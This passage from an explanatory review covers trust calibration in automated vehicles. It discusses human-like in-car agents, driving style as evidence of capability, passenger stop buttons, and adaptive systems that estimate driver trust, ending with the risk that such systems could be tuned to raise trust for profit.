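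The more human-like figure did increase trust among people unfamiliar with in-car information systems. This is worrying for calibration, because people who know little about a system are the least equipped to question a good impression of it. However, the participants were driving the car themselves, so their trust was in the assistant.

*In-Vehicle Virtual Agents* (2025), another review, notes that researchers also disagree about what counts as human-like and how to measure its effects. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Waytz and colleagues, for example, would have reported no significant difference in trust between Iris and the plain car if they had used only their questionnaire.

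### Using the driver's name and expressing emotion

*Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025) tested whether trust keeps rising as a car gains human-like features, as it should if a more human-like car always seemed more competent. The study had 84 participants, about 21 in each of four groups. Depending on the group, the car called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither.

People whose car both expressed emotion and used their name were more likely to think it could feel than people whose car did only one of these. But they were less likely to act as though they trusted the car than those whose car only expressed emotion. They also found the car less useful than people whose car had only one of the features, and were less willing to use it than those whose car only used their name.

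People perceived more of a mind in the car but trusted it less, which conflicts with a simple version of Waytz and colleagues' theory. Distinguishing thinking from feeling could reconcile the results, since a passenger might welcome a car that seems to plan ahead but not one that seems to get nervous at junctions. The researchers instead suggest an "uncanny valley of mind", in which a machine becomes unsettling when it seems to have too much inner life.

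The groups were so small that the exact pattern may not replicate. The experiment also varied the car's politeness rather than its capability, so it can't show which group's trust best matched what the car could do.

### A robot beside the driver

Designers can also put a robot in the car. In *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance*, 24 people aged 19 to 33 each took four simulated drives with conditional automation. A voice alone gave the messages on two drives, and a humanoid robot about 56 cm tall gave them on the other two. The messages were either terse, such as "Exit ahead", or conversational, such as "We are entering a new road."

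The voice and the robot gave the same information, all of it correct, but drivers rated the robot's responses as more accurate (5.2 against 4.9 on average) and trusted it slightly more (5.3 against 5.1). Having a body had a small but clear effect on how accurate the robot seemed, though it had no bearing on its actual accuracy.

Preferences showed the opposite pattern, with 17 of the 24 drivers choosing one of the voices as their favourite. Several found the robot distracting or disliked it looking at them. Seventeen also preferred a conversational style, which some compared to having another passenger in the car, but they did not trust it more than the terse style.

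The researchers paused each drive twice to test what drivers knew about the traffic around them and what was likely to happen next. Drivers did worse with the conversational style. The researchers suspect that these drivers felt comfortable and relied on the car to tell them what they needed to know. The wording could also explain the difference, because "Red light ahead" points to something on the road more directly than "We are waiting for the signal to turn green."

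Drivers still took over more smoothly with the conversational style, keeping a steadier position in their lane around roadworks and swerving less sharply in the other take-overs. Reaction times were the same with both styles, about 1.4 seconds, which is unsurprising because the take-over requests used identical words. The conversational style went with poorer awareness before the take-over but better control after it. The study had 24 participants and many measures, so either result could be partly due to chance.

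Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing calibration in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* because they varied the robot's accuracy. Forty-eight students each took one drive with a robot that was always right and another with a robot that got one of the three pieces of information in each message wrong. For example, it might say a construction site was three miles ahead when the site was a quarter of a mile away.

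| | Always right | One-third wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust | 4.89 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Trust based on evidence of ability | 4.75 | 4.37 | 0.05 |
| Trust based on an emotional bond | 2.39 | 2.33 | 0.66 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.78 | 3.41 | 0.03 |
| Social presence | 5.34 | 5.31 | 0.86 |

The students judged the inaccurate robot less intelligent than the accurate one, but their general trust was barely lower, and they were about as likely to take over when it asked. They also felt just as strongly that they were with another mind. This feeling, called social presence, may therefore be a poor guide to whether a car's messages are true.

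Every drive included a robot, so we don't know whether students would have reacted more strongly to the same errors from a plain voice. In Kaufman and colleagues' video experiment, wrong explanations sharply reduced confidence. The robots' charm may have protected them from a similar loss, but some of their errors may also have been hard to notice or easy to forgive, such as mistaking fog for rain. To find out whether human-like features weaken calibration, researchers would need to vary those features and accuracy independently, as in the two-by-two test of good and poor cars.

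### The character is usually not the driver

Hardin thinks designers have overlooked a more basic misunderstanding. A talking character is often presented as the car, but in most research systems it is separate from the driving software. He describes three possible arrangements of the character and the software.

- The character watches what the car does and comments on it, like another passenger. When it explains why the car braked, it is guessing.
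- The driving software gives the character some information, such as which parts of the camera image influenced a decision, and the character puts this into words.
- The character is part of the driving software and can influence what the car does.

A passenger can't easily tell these apart, because the character may sound equally confident in all three. Hardin worries that people will give too much authority to a character that is only guessing, and feel betrayed if they find out. He notes that researchers haven't studied whether people discover the separation for themselves, or how they react to learning about it.

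Connecting the character to the driving software would make its answers better informed but create another danger. In Hardin's example, a passenger complains that the car is too cautious, and the character responds by making it cut off other traffic. If the character can't change the driving, it should at least make that clear.

Trust in a character does not necessarily mean trust in the car. In an experiment by Bond and colleagues, 40 participants drove a simulated car with no automation. They rated an assistant based on ChatGPT as more competent than one with scripted lines, felt more emotional trust in it, and drove more steadily with it. These are good results for a companion, but the experiment could not measure trust in the car's driving ability because the car did not drive itself.

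Giving each part of the car its own character might keep people from judging the steering by the quality of the music recommendations. Wintersberger (2023) tried this with people who had to supervise a Level 2 car while reading and talking to the characters. He expected it to help them adjust their trust to each part of the system, but their questionnaire answers, monitoring and driving behaviour did not confirm this.

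Hardin takes an earlier report of this work as a sign that separate characters probably won't be enough. But Wintersberger found that participants already distinguished the parts well and based their trust mainly on the driving automation. The design may have failed to help because there was little confusion to correct. It might help more with people who have only known the car as a single personality. Premstaller, Kotsios and Wintersberger (2023) have since explored teams of characters with bodies in *Embodied Conversational Agent Teams for Trust Calibration in Automated Vehicles*, using comic strips that arranged the characters like a company's staff or a spaceship's crew.

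### Comfort and evidence

The case for social design begins with people who are afraid of cars that would drive them safely. Waytz and colleagues point out that even the best technology is of little benefit if people won't use it. A nervous passenger in a capable driverless car may spend the ride watching every junction, or needlessly stop the car in moving traffic. A friendly voice that prevents this does some good, even if it teaches the passenger nothing about the car.

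Wallbridge and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Average discomfort was 157 with Avia, 206 with the impersonal voice and 228 with no speech, although everyone had just watched the car hit someone. The style of speech did not reliably change trust, so it may be possible to make people more comfortable without making them overconfident. However, people who felt less discomfort also tended to trust the car more, so comfort and trust may be hard to separate. The participants were watching a video at home, and the researchers had not selected them for anxiety about automated cars. A voice that pleases the average viewer might irritate a frightened passenger who wants facts.

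How a car speaks can also affect whether people cooperate. *Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers’ trust in autonomous vehicles* reports two experiments in which participants found polite cars more sociable and trustworthy and their instructions more acceptable, which could help when a car asks someone to fasten a seat belt. Jin et al. note that purely logical explanations may do little to address people's emotions in stressful situations, while reassurance and empathy can foster trust in some contexts.

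Comfort is riskier when a person may have to take over, because a driver who feels good but isn't following the traffic is a poor backup. In Zieger and colleagues' experiment, students who had spent 12 minutes writing about a happy memory answered 52% of questions about the driving situation correctly, compared with 71% for those who had described their previous day. The writing task hardly changed how happy the students said they were, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

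The main objection to social design is that warmth is no evidence of driving skill. We can make this precise with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a car is a good driver after a passenger hears its friendly voice:

odds after = odds before × (share of good cars with a friendly voice ÷ share of poor cars with one)

If 70% of good cars and 70% of poor cars have friendly voices, a passenger learns nothing from a friendly voice about whether the car is good. A defender of social design might reply that companies that take care over the voice probably take care over the driving too. Suppose 60% of good cars have friendly voices but only 40% of poor ones do. Good cars are then 1.5 times as likely as poor ones to have a friendly voice, so a passenger who thought the car had a 50% chance of being good should raise that to 60% after hearing one.

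A pleasant voice would probably not remain a sign of a capable car. Adding one costs much less than making a car better at detecting cyclists, so if passengers started choosing cars by their voices, the makers of poor cars would add pleasant voices too. Even while the sign was reliable, it would only help people choose between cars. If a voice sounds equally warm on a clear motorway and in thick fog, passengers can't use it to judge where the car is likely to perform badly.

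The same objection applies to using social design to influence what people do. *Elaborating Feedback Strategies* (2016) describes a study in which feedback from the car persuaded drivers to leave the automation on, with the aim of making the roads safer. This helps when the car drives better than the person but is dangerous when it doesn't, and a persuasive character would be equally convincing in either case.

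Designers could keep the comfort of a friendly voice and avoid some of the danger by having it say when the car is less capable. Researchers could check this by running the two-by-two test on nervous passengers with a friendly voice and a plain one, measuring their comfort separately from their predictions of what the car can handle. The friendly voice would be worth having if it made passengers more comfortable and they could still tell the two cars apart as well as they could with the plain voice.

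## Driving style and passenger controls

Even passengers who ignore the screen and mute the voice get clues about the car's skill from how it brakes, turns and keeps its place in the lane. A car that stays in the middle of its lane has probably located the lane markings accurately, and one that brakes well before a red light probably detected the light early. A long gap to the vehicle ahead gives the car more time to react, but passengers can't tell whether the designers chose the gap as an extra margin or because the car reacts slowly. Hesitation is harder still to interpret. A car may creep into a junction because it can't reliably identify something it has detected, or because it needs a view past a parked van.

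### Keeping to the lane

Price, Venkatraman and colleagues (2016), in *Psychophysics of Trust in Vehicle Control Algorithms*, varied how far a simulated car drifted sideways before it corrected its steering. The further it drifted, the less people trusted it, and the relationship followed a power law, which we can write as

trust = a × drift^(−b)

Here *a* sets a person's overall level of trust and *b* is how sensitive they are to drift. Each doubling of the drift lowers trust by the same percentage. If *b* were 0.2, for example, trust would fall by 13% when the drift grew from 5 to 10 centimetres, and by another 13% when it grew from 10 to 20. People differed substantially in both *a* and *b*. A follow-up, *Characterizing Driver Trust in Vehicle Control Algorithm Parameters* (Domeyer, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2018), found that adding other characteristics of the steering software did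 not improve its model of trust.

*A Question of Trust* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2016), a field study on real roads, found that imprecise lane position also lowered trust. *A Study on Driver Experience in Autonomous Car* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2017), by three of the same researchers, appears to describe the same fieldwork. Six people rode in a prototype on a Seoul university campus for up to six days, covering about 10 km a day, with a technician in the driver's seat. About 80% had a positive attitude to self-driving cars beforehand, but their attitudes worsened and their distrust grew after they rode in one.

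Some of this distrust was justified, because the car sometimes failed to detect its lane. But participants also became very anxious when it crossed the centre line in places where a human driver would have had to cross it too. One said the situation hadn't been dangerous, but that they had still wondered whether the car was driving properly.

Accurate steering can also look like a fault. In a simulator study by Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, the car made small corrections to stay in the centre of its lane. When the researchers asked which behaviour had not met expectations, half of the 38 answers were about the steering, and these corrections surprised people most.

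### A gentle driver and an abrupt one

In *Exploring automated vehicle driving styles as a source of trust information*, Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) compared two complete driving styles. Eighteen people aged 20 to 55 rode around a Swedish test track in a Volvo that they believed was driving itself. A test driver, whom the researchers introduced as a technician, drove it from the back seat using hidden controls. He drove one run defensively, braking early and gently and leaving plenty of room around other road users, and the other aggressively, braking later and harder and leaving smaller gaps.

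In Ekman's *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020), the defensive driving style had a median trust rating of 6 out of 7, and the aggressive style had 5. The difference was smaller in a questionnaire given after each run, at 6 against 5.5. Participants found the defensive car more predictable, mainly because it acted earlier and more calmly.

The braking figures suggest why. The distance a car needs to stop is

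distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The defensive driver braked at up to 0.13 g (13% of the acceleration due to gravity) and the aggressive one at up to 0.32 g. From 80 km/h, a car needs about 190 metres to stop at 0.13 g and 80 metres at 0.32 g. A passenger approaching a red light in the aggressive car would therefore wait about five seconds longer to learn whether it would stop.

Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in what?*, broke the ratings down by situation.

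| Situation | Median trust, defensive | Median trust, aggressive | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Overtaking a car | 5 | 5 | No |
| Roundabout | 6 | 6 | No |
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 6 | 5 | No |
| Closing barrier | 6.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Passing a cyclist | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Oncoming car | 6 | 6 | No |

Gentle driving did not always look skilful. One participant called the defensive car "a bit sluggish and a bit stupid" and compared its overtaking to a grandmother's driving. The criticism of the overtaking was fair, because a car that accelerates slowly spends longer on the wrong side of the road. Accelerating from 50 to 80 km/h takes more than nine seconds at the defensive driver's highest rate and less than four at the aggressive driver's.

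At the crossing, the defensive car slowed and kept rolling, while the aggressive car stopped completely. In interviews, participants said the full stop seemed considerate to the pedestrian and increased their trust. Their ratings during the ride tended to favour the defensive car, so people may remember a manoeuvre differently from how they felt about it at the time.

The same person drove on both runs, so the experiment shows that style changes trust but not that it improves calibration.

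Passengers' own driving habits also affect how they judge a car's driving style. In a 2023 study, *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust*, both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful automated cars more than aggressive ones. But aggressive drivers trusted the aggressive cars more than careful drivers did, so at least one group must have been wrong about how far to trust those cars.

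### When smoothness is good evidence

A car with poor detection cannot easily brake gently for a visible hazard. If a car travelling at 80 km/h first detects a red light from 100 metres away and brakes at only 0.13 g, it will reach the light at about 56 km/h. To stop in time, it has to brake about twice as hard. A car that stops gently must therefore have detected the light early or used a map to anticipate it. Hard braking is weaker evidence of poor detection, because the designers may have chosen a brisk driving style.

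Even good evidence of this kind applies only to similar situations, and passengers learn little from easy ones. For example, Ekman and colleagues point out that passing an oncoming car on a straight road doesn't test the car's limits.

Trust can grow even when people don't see whether the car can cope, as Walker and colleagues found in a simulator study. Sixty-two people approached nine situations, including a pedestrian crossing and a junction with a truck approaching. The researchers paused the simulation before the car dealt with each one and asked how sure participants were that it could cope. Average general trust still rose from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7 over the session.

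Three engineers developing the real vehicle had separately rated how reliably it would handle the same situations. Participants trusted the car less than the engineers did at the pedestrian crossing, behind a stationary bus and at a roadblock. They trusted it more at the junction, where the engineers worried that it might not detect the truck, and on a hill that could hide oncoming traffic. The engineers were estimating the reliability of an unfinished car, so their ratings are only a rough guide to its capability.

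Walker and colleagues recommend a more defensive driving style for first-time users to improve trust calibration. This might help at the pedestrian crossing, where people trusted the car too little. But if defensive driving raised trust everywhere, it would increase over-trust at the junction.

A car can even be smoother because it handles hazards worse. Its software brakes when its confidence that there is an obstacle passes a threshold. Suppose that with a low threshold, a car brakes needlessly 20 times in 1,000 km and fails to brake for one in every 1,000 pedestrians who step into its path. With a higher threshold, it brakes needlessly only twice but fails to brake for five in every 1,000 pedestrians. After 50 such encounters each, 78% of passengers in the smoother car would not have experienced a failure. They would also have felt far fewer jolts than passengers in the other car, so they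 would probably trust their car more even though it is more dangerous.

Passengers can make the opposite mistake when a car stops for something they can't see. If a van hides a child from a passenger but not from the car's roof sensors, the passenger feels the car brake on an apparently empty road, just as they would in a false alarm. A short spoken reason could help, because passengers can't tell the two apart from the movement alone.

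Drivers who supervise the automation act on these cues too. Song and Shangguan, in *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, analysed YouTube videos of people using full self-driving systems. The drivers treated the car's moment-to-moment movements as signs of where it was heading and what might go wrong, and used them to decide when to take over. Taking over from a car that is only hesitating usually does little harm. The greater danger is a car that drives smoothly towards something it hasn't detected, because its movement gives the driver no warning.

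### Buttons for passengers

Passengers in a driverless car can't take the wheel if they dislike how the ride feels, but designers can give them a button to stop the car, slow it down or make it pull over. Most of the riders in Seoul wanted some way to step in, which is why they generally preferred conditional automation to a driverless car, according to Lee and colleagues. However, one rider kept looking at the steering wheel as it turned by itself, felt more anxious because of it, and thought they would feel better without one.

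In a virtual reality experiment with 36 people, Avgousti gave passengers two buttons, each of which affected the car for seven seconds. The experiment also compared spoken and written explanations.

| What the car was doing | "Inform" button | "Intervene" button |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping for an obstacle | Slowed down sooner | Ignored the obstacle and kept going |
| Passing a partial blockage slowly | Slowed down further | Stopped, then resumed |
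| Driving normally | Slowed down briefly | Stopped, then resumed |

Everyone took three drives in the same order, first with no buttons or explanations, then with buttons only, and finally a longer drive with both. Afterwards, 17 people described the buttons positively, and their average trust was 5.03 out of 7. The other 19, whose views were mixed, neutral or negative, averaged 4.35. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.047).

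People who viewed the buttons positively also trusted the car more, but the experiment can't show that the buttons increased their trust, as Avgousti concludes. He measured trust in the car only once, after the drive with both buttons and explanations, so there is no rating of a car without buttons for comparison. People who already trusted the car may have been more inclined to like its features, including the buttons. Participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation also trusted the car more (a correlation of 0.48), which fits that explanation. Designers therefore can't tell from this result how adding buttons would affect trust.

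Thirty-two of the 36 participants found the drive with both buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable. Of the other two drives, 24 preferred the one with only buttons and 12 preferred the one with neither. One participant said that control without explanations was stressful "because I feel like I HAVE to intervene". But participants always took the drive with both last, when they were most used to the simulation. On the buttons-only drive, Avgousti had told them to press the buttons as often as they could, which may have made that drive less pleasant.

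### Control and the feeling of control

One participant said that having the option to intervene gave them "peace of mind, even though I hardly used it". Another was sometimes unsure whether pressing a button would change anything. A button that did nothing might have reassured the first participant just as much, at least until they needed it to work.

A dummy button leaves the car's capability unchanged, so if it raises trust, it does so without giving passengers any reason to trust the car more. A working stop button doesn't improve the car's own driving either, but it can make the ride safer. Whether it does depends on how well passengers use it. Suppose the car would mishandle a share *f* of situations, and the passenger stops it in time in a share *r* of those. The passenger also stops it needlessly in a share *n* of the situations it would have handled, and each needless stop has a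 chance *h* of causing harm, such as a collision from behind. The button makes the ride safer if

f × r > (1 − f) × n × h

A stop button helps if the passenger presses it needlessly in fewer than about one in ten situations, assuming the car mishandles 2% of situations, the passenger catches half of these, and a tenth of needless stops cause harm. If the car mishandles only 0.1% of situations, the limit falls to about one in 200. An under-trusting passenger can therefore do more net harm with the button in a better car.

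Real passengers might not meet such a limit. Avgousti's participants each pressed the buttons about seven times on average during a ten-minute drive with five obstacles or slowdowns, although many presses only slowed the car. In Khastgir and colleagues' simulator, where the emergency stop button worked, most crashes happened because people pressed it too late.

Some robotaxis have a pull-over button, which should make needless presses less harmful because the car can choose a safe place to stop. But the car takes longer to stop, so the button is less useful in an emergency. The "Intervene" button had a worse flaw, since it could make the car drive on towards an obstacle it had correctly detected. Designers could avoid this by allowing passengers only to make the car more cautious.

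Avgousti points out that some interventions that prevented no collision weren't exactly mistakes. A passenger might slow the car because it was passing a stopped van more closely than they liked. He suggests letting passengers adjust the driving style or safety margins, as drivers already do with the following distance in adaptive cruise control. At 80 km/h, lengthening the gap to the vehicle ahead from one second to two adds 22 metres. The longer gap gives the car more room to brake and makes the passenger feel safer, and the passenger can choose it before setting off instead of having to judge an emergency.

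## Systems that estimate trust and adjust the interface

A passenger who chooses a longer following distance is adjusting the car manually. Some researchers are trying to automate such adjustments with systems that estimate how much a person trusts the car, then change its voice messages or displays. Most of this work concerns people who may have to drive, whose takeovers the system can use to estimate trust.

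### The loop

A complete system repeats these steps throughout the drive.

1. Sensors record where the driver looks, whether they take over and how much they use something else, such as a game on a tablet.
2. Software estimates the driver's trust from this behaviour and from recent events, such as a false alarm.
3. It estimates the car's capability in the current situation.
4. It subtracts capability from trust and checks whether the gap exceeds a set threshold.
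5. If trust is too high, the car warns the driver. If trust is too low, it explains or encourages. Otherwise it stays silent.

Some of the equipment for estimating trust is already in production cars. Perello-March, Burns and colleagues note in *Integrating trust in automation into driver state monitoring systems* that these cars monitor drivers for drowsiness, fatigue and distraction.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2020) tested such a loop for conditional automation. The car encouraged drivers who trusted it too little and warned those who trusted it too much. Trust moved in the intended direction in both cases, and the average period of miscalibration fell by about 40%.

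This result for trust is encouraging, but drivers' reliance might not have improved as much. Any system that infers trust from glances also risks circularity, because a warning may make a driver look up from the tablet, and the system will then record lower trust even if the driver's opinion of the car has not changed.

### Tracking trust with a Kalman filter

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also built an estimator for the second step. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method that combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. The underlying model has two equations:

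T(k+1) = a T(k) + b₁ L(k) + b₂ F(k) + b₃ M(k) + u(k)

y(k) = c T(k) + w(k)

T is trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and k counts the events on the drive. L is 1 after a correct alarm, F is 1 after a false alarm, and M is 1 after the car misses an obstacle. Each is otherwise 0. The number a sets how much trust carries over from one event to the next, the three b's set how much each kind of event raises or lowers trust, and u is the remaining, unexplained change.

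The second equation links trust to behaviour. For example, y could be the percentage of time the driver spends looking at the tablet, c is how strongly y depends on trust, and w is variation in y from other causes. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also measured how much of the time drivers used the automation and how well they did at their other task, and gave each measure its own c.

After each event, the filter predicts trust from the first equation, then corrects the prediction using the driver's behaviour:

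K = cP / (c²P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (y − c × prediction)

P is the variance of the prediction, R is the variance of w, and K is the weight the filter gives to the surprise in the driver's behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current estimate is 70, a is 1 and a false alarm lowers trust by 5 points. After a false alarm the prediction is 65. If c is 0.8, a driver with that much trust should look at the tablet 52% of the time, but the camera records 62%. With P = 100 and R = 96,

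K = 80 / (64 + 96) = 0.5

new estimate = 65 + 0.5 × (62 − 52) = 70

The driver looked at the tablet more than predicted, so the filter cancels the expected drop in trust. The variance shrinks from 100 to 60, but the typical error is still about 8 points. If the car's capability in this situation is 60 on the same scale, the best guess is that the driver over-trusts it by 10 points. But their trust could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 85, so they might instead trust it slightly too little.

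### How close the estimates came

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the filter in a simulator with 80 people whose average age was 25. The car could keep its lane and speed but could not steer around abandoned vehicles, so drivers had to take over when it warned them of one. In between, they earned points by finding a letter Q among Os on a screen. Each of their two drives had 12 events. For a quarter of the participants, every alarm was correct. The others had four false alarms, four misses, or two of each per drive.

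After each event, drivers chose one of five answers about whether their trust had fallen or risen. They filled in a full questionnaire at the end, and the researchers worked backwards from that score to estimate trust after each event, counting each step of change as three points out of 100.

The researchers fitted the model to 76 people and tested it on the other four. Its typical error was under 10 points for one of them and under 20 for the other three. The estimates generally improved during a drive, though 12 events were too few for the filter to catch up with one driver's trust. These errors are large for the purpose because, by the researchers' scoring, a single event could change trust by at most six points. An error of 15 points could therefore hide the effect of two or three serious failures.

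The behaviour of one of the four drivers also misled the filter. After a false alarm, this driver reported less trust but spent more time on the letter task, used the automation more and scored more points, so the filter's estimate of trust rose. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $35 for high scores on the letter task, so some may have kept their eyes on it for the money.

Other researchers have looked for better evidence of trust. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* uses driving behaviour. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) used the body's reactions, and concluded that its predictions needed to improve before practical use. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cranfield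 University and Jaguar Land Rover, also uses the body's reactions.

### Choosing how much to show

A system that adjusts a car's display to the driver's trust also has to account for workload, because extra information gives the driver more to process. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) presents a decision model that weighs trust against workload. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the relevant state can't be observed directly.

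Researchers used a game about a robot adviser to develop a system that estimates trust and adjusts the interface. Players searched 15 buildings per mission, and before each one the robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but a player in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time. It could show its recommendation alone, the recommendation with a bar for the level of danger it had sensed, or both of these with seven thermal images from inside the building.

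The model treats trust and workload as either low or high. It infers trust from whether the player follows the advice, and workload from how long they take to decide. After each decision it updates the probability b(s) of each combination of states s. It then picks the display d with the highest value of

Σ b(s) × Q(s, d)

where Q(s, d) is the total future reward that the model expects from showing d to a player in state s. The reward is itself a weighted sum:

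reward = ζ × (reward for good decisions) + (1 − ζ) × (reward for quick decisions)

A designer who cares more about good decisions chooses a ζ closer to 1.

We can work out from the penalties when players should follow the robot.

| Robot's advice | Average search time if followed | Average search time if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

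Players should therefore reject advice to wear light armour unless they have other evidence, even though that advice is right as often as advice to wear heavy armour. How much people should rely on a machine depends on how much harm its mistakes do as well as on its accuracy. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the model chooses displays that raise trust. When the robot recommends light armour and trust is probably high, the model shows more information so that players can catch an error.

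Trust in this model is nearly the same as agreement. Players follow the advice 98% of the time in the high-trust state and reject it more than 99% of the time in the low-trust state. A player who sees gunmen in the thermal images and sensibly overrules the robot will therefore look distrustful, even if they still think the robot gives good advice overall.

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people, then tested three adaptive versions on two further groups of 100 and 97. Always showing the thermal images led to the best decisions but slowed people down. The adaptive versions fell between the least and most detailed displays on both decision quality and speed. The version with ζ at 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than always showing the medium display.

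Adapting the display thus produced a compromise. It is unclear how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed, because a system that switched between displays at random would probably also produce intermediate results. A stronger test would show a second group the same sequence of displays as the first, regardless of the second group's behaviour. If the first group still did better, that would suggest that the estimates helped. The same test would also work for warnings in cars.

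*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) adapted the approach to hands-off supervised driving. A patent, *System and method for providing adaptive trust calibration in driving automation*, describes a similar system that uses the driver's gaze and reliance on the automation to set how much information the car shows.

### Ranges instead of best guesses

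Kalman filters and Akash's model both need probabilities for how people vary, which are hard to learn from one driver's short history. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, instead calculate a range that should contain the driver's true state. They track trust, perceived risk and workload, each from 0 to 1:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B d(k) + C + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ ε

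Here x holds the three states, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. A, B and C describe how a particular driver responds. The model limits the error w to at most ε but doesn't assign probabilities to its values.

Each second, the range widens to allow for this error, then narrows when the system rules out states that don't fit what the driver is doing. As a simplified example, suppose a driver's trust was between 0.60 and 0.80 a second ago and can change by up to 0.02 in a second. The range is now 0.58 to 0.82. If the driver leaves the car in control, and has only ever done so with trust above 0.65, the range narrows to 0.65 to 0.82. If the car's capability is 0.70, the system can't determine whether the driver trusts the car too much or too little, which is a good reason for it to stay silent.

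If no state fits the driver's behaviour, the model must be wrong, so the system learns a new one the next time it can ask the driver how they feel.

Jeevanandam and Jain tested the method on 20 people using conditional automation in a simulator. While the car was stopped at some junctions, participants rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. The system learned from the first part of each person's data and estimated a range of possible states for the rest. For 11 of the 14 people with individual results, the range was consistent with at least 75% of their later ratings. But for two of the four people whose later ratings were all consistent with it, the range covered more than a third of all possible states on average, which is wide enough to fit most answers.

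The system was better at predicting reliance. For a pair of moments, one when a driver was using the automation and one when they were not, its predictions a minute ahead gave the first a higher probability of use about 82% of the time on average. The figure was 76% for a common probabilistic method and 68% for a model that ignored the driver's recent behaviour. At 15 seconds ahead, the figures were closer, at 74%, 72% and 67%.

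The automation never made a mistake in this experiment, although participants didn't know that. The study therefore tested whether a system can follow a driver's state, not whether it can recognise over-trust. Jeevanandam and Jain have not yet used the estimates to change what a car shows.

### Where the loop breaks

A glance at the road can mean distrust or curiosity, and a takeover can also have more than one cause. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), Jeevanandam and Jain found that trust, perceived risk and workload influence reliance in different combinations for different people. An explanation might help a driver who took over out of distrust, but it would add to the workload of a driver who took over because the display was already too much to follow.

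If dangerous over-trust is rare, even a fairly accurate detector would often give unnecessary warnings. Suppose over-trust is dangerous in 50 of every 1,000 moments, and a system detects 40 of these but also flags 95 of the other 950. About 70% of its warnings would go to drivers who didn't need them. Those drivers might then trust the car less than they should.

A model of the average driver will fit some people badly. *Toward Trust-calibrated Customized Vehicle Automation*, a 2022 thesis, identifies "confident" and "skeptical" patterns in how trust changes during use. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) cites evidence that older adults tend to over-trust automation more than younger people do. A system can start with an average model and adjust it to each driver, but only if the driver's behavior varies. Jeevanandam and Jain had to exclude three people who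 either always or never relied on the automation during the learning period. A driver who always leaves the car in control would pose the same problem, even though a warning system most needs an accurate model of that driver.

The most serious weakness is the car's estimate of its own capability. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' filter requires data on when the car has missed an obstacle, but the car can't always recognize a miss, because it would have to detect the obstacle to do so. They suggest that the car could detect some missed obstacles as it gets closer to them, or let drivers report them.

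If the car doesn't register its own mistake, the loop could make the driver's trust less accurate. For example, a driver might see the car fail to detect a cyclist and lower their trust from 80 to 50, which matches the car's true capability on that street. The car has no record of the cyclist and estimates its capability at 85, so it calculates that the driver under-trusts it by 35 points and reassures them.

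Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, found related problems when they built a complete loop for a chatbot and ran it for 15 sessions. The system based its initial estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness on a general benchmark instead of evidence about the specific task. For a car, this would be like starting a drive in fog with an estimate based on its average success rate on all roads. The system's responses also didn't depend on risk, even though Ding and colleagues had set its thresholds according to risk.

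Their third problem was the choice of response. The system was designed to respond to over-trust with explanations, but corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where Ding and colleagues observed them. Cars could sometimes follow this example by changing their own behaviour instead of trying to change the driver's mind. A car could slow down in fog or, as Jeevanandam and Jain suggest, give an over-trusting driver more notice before a takeover. Both responses still depend on the car recognising the problem.

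### Raising trust for profit

A system that can lower excessive trust can also raise trust that is already high enough. The method in Akash and colleagues' model selects displays that produce whatever the designers reward, which need not be calibrated trust. In this case, the designers rewarded good and quick decisions. If a company that charges a monthly fee for automation rewarded minutes of use instead, the same method would select displays that kept people using the automation.

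A company could also leave the reward unchanged and overstate the car's capability. Suppose a driver's trust is 70 and the car's true capability is 60.

| | Accurate capability | Overstated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability used by the system | 60 | 80 |
| Gap it calculates | +10 | −10 |
| Response | Warn | Encourage |
| Driver's trust if the response succeeds | 60 | 80 |
| True gap afterwards | 0 | +20 |

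In both columns, the system would record the driver as perfectly calibrated. This could happen even if every message were true. The car might explain its successes to drivers who were losing trust and not mention its limits. Engineers with good intentions would get the same result if they were too optimistic about their software.

If a system persuaded drivers to trust the car more than its capability justified, this would be harder to detect than a misleading brochure, which every buyer can read. Each driver would get different messages, timed for when they were most likely to work. An auditor would need the system's records of estimated capability to compare with how often the car actually handled situations successfully. Knowing what the system was rewarded for would also help.

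Regulators could instead allow these systems to warn passengers but not to encourage them. The rule would have few drawbacks under supervised automation, where under-trust does little harm. It would be harder to defend for driverless cars, where encouragement can help frightened passengers most, although the company providing it has a conflict of interest because it earns money from every ride.

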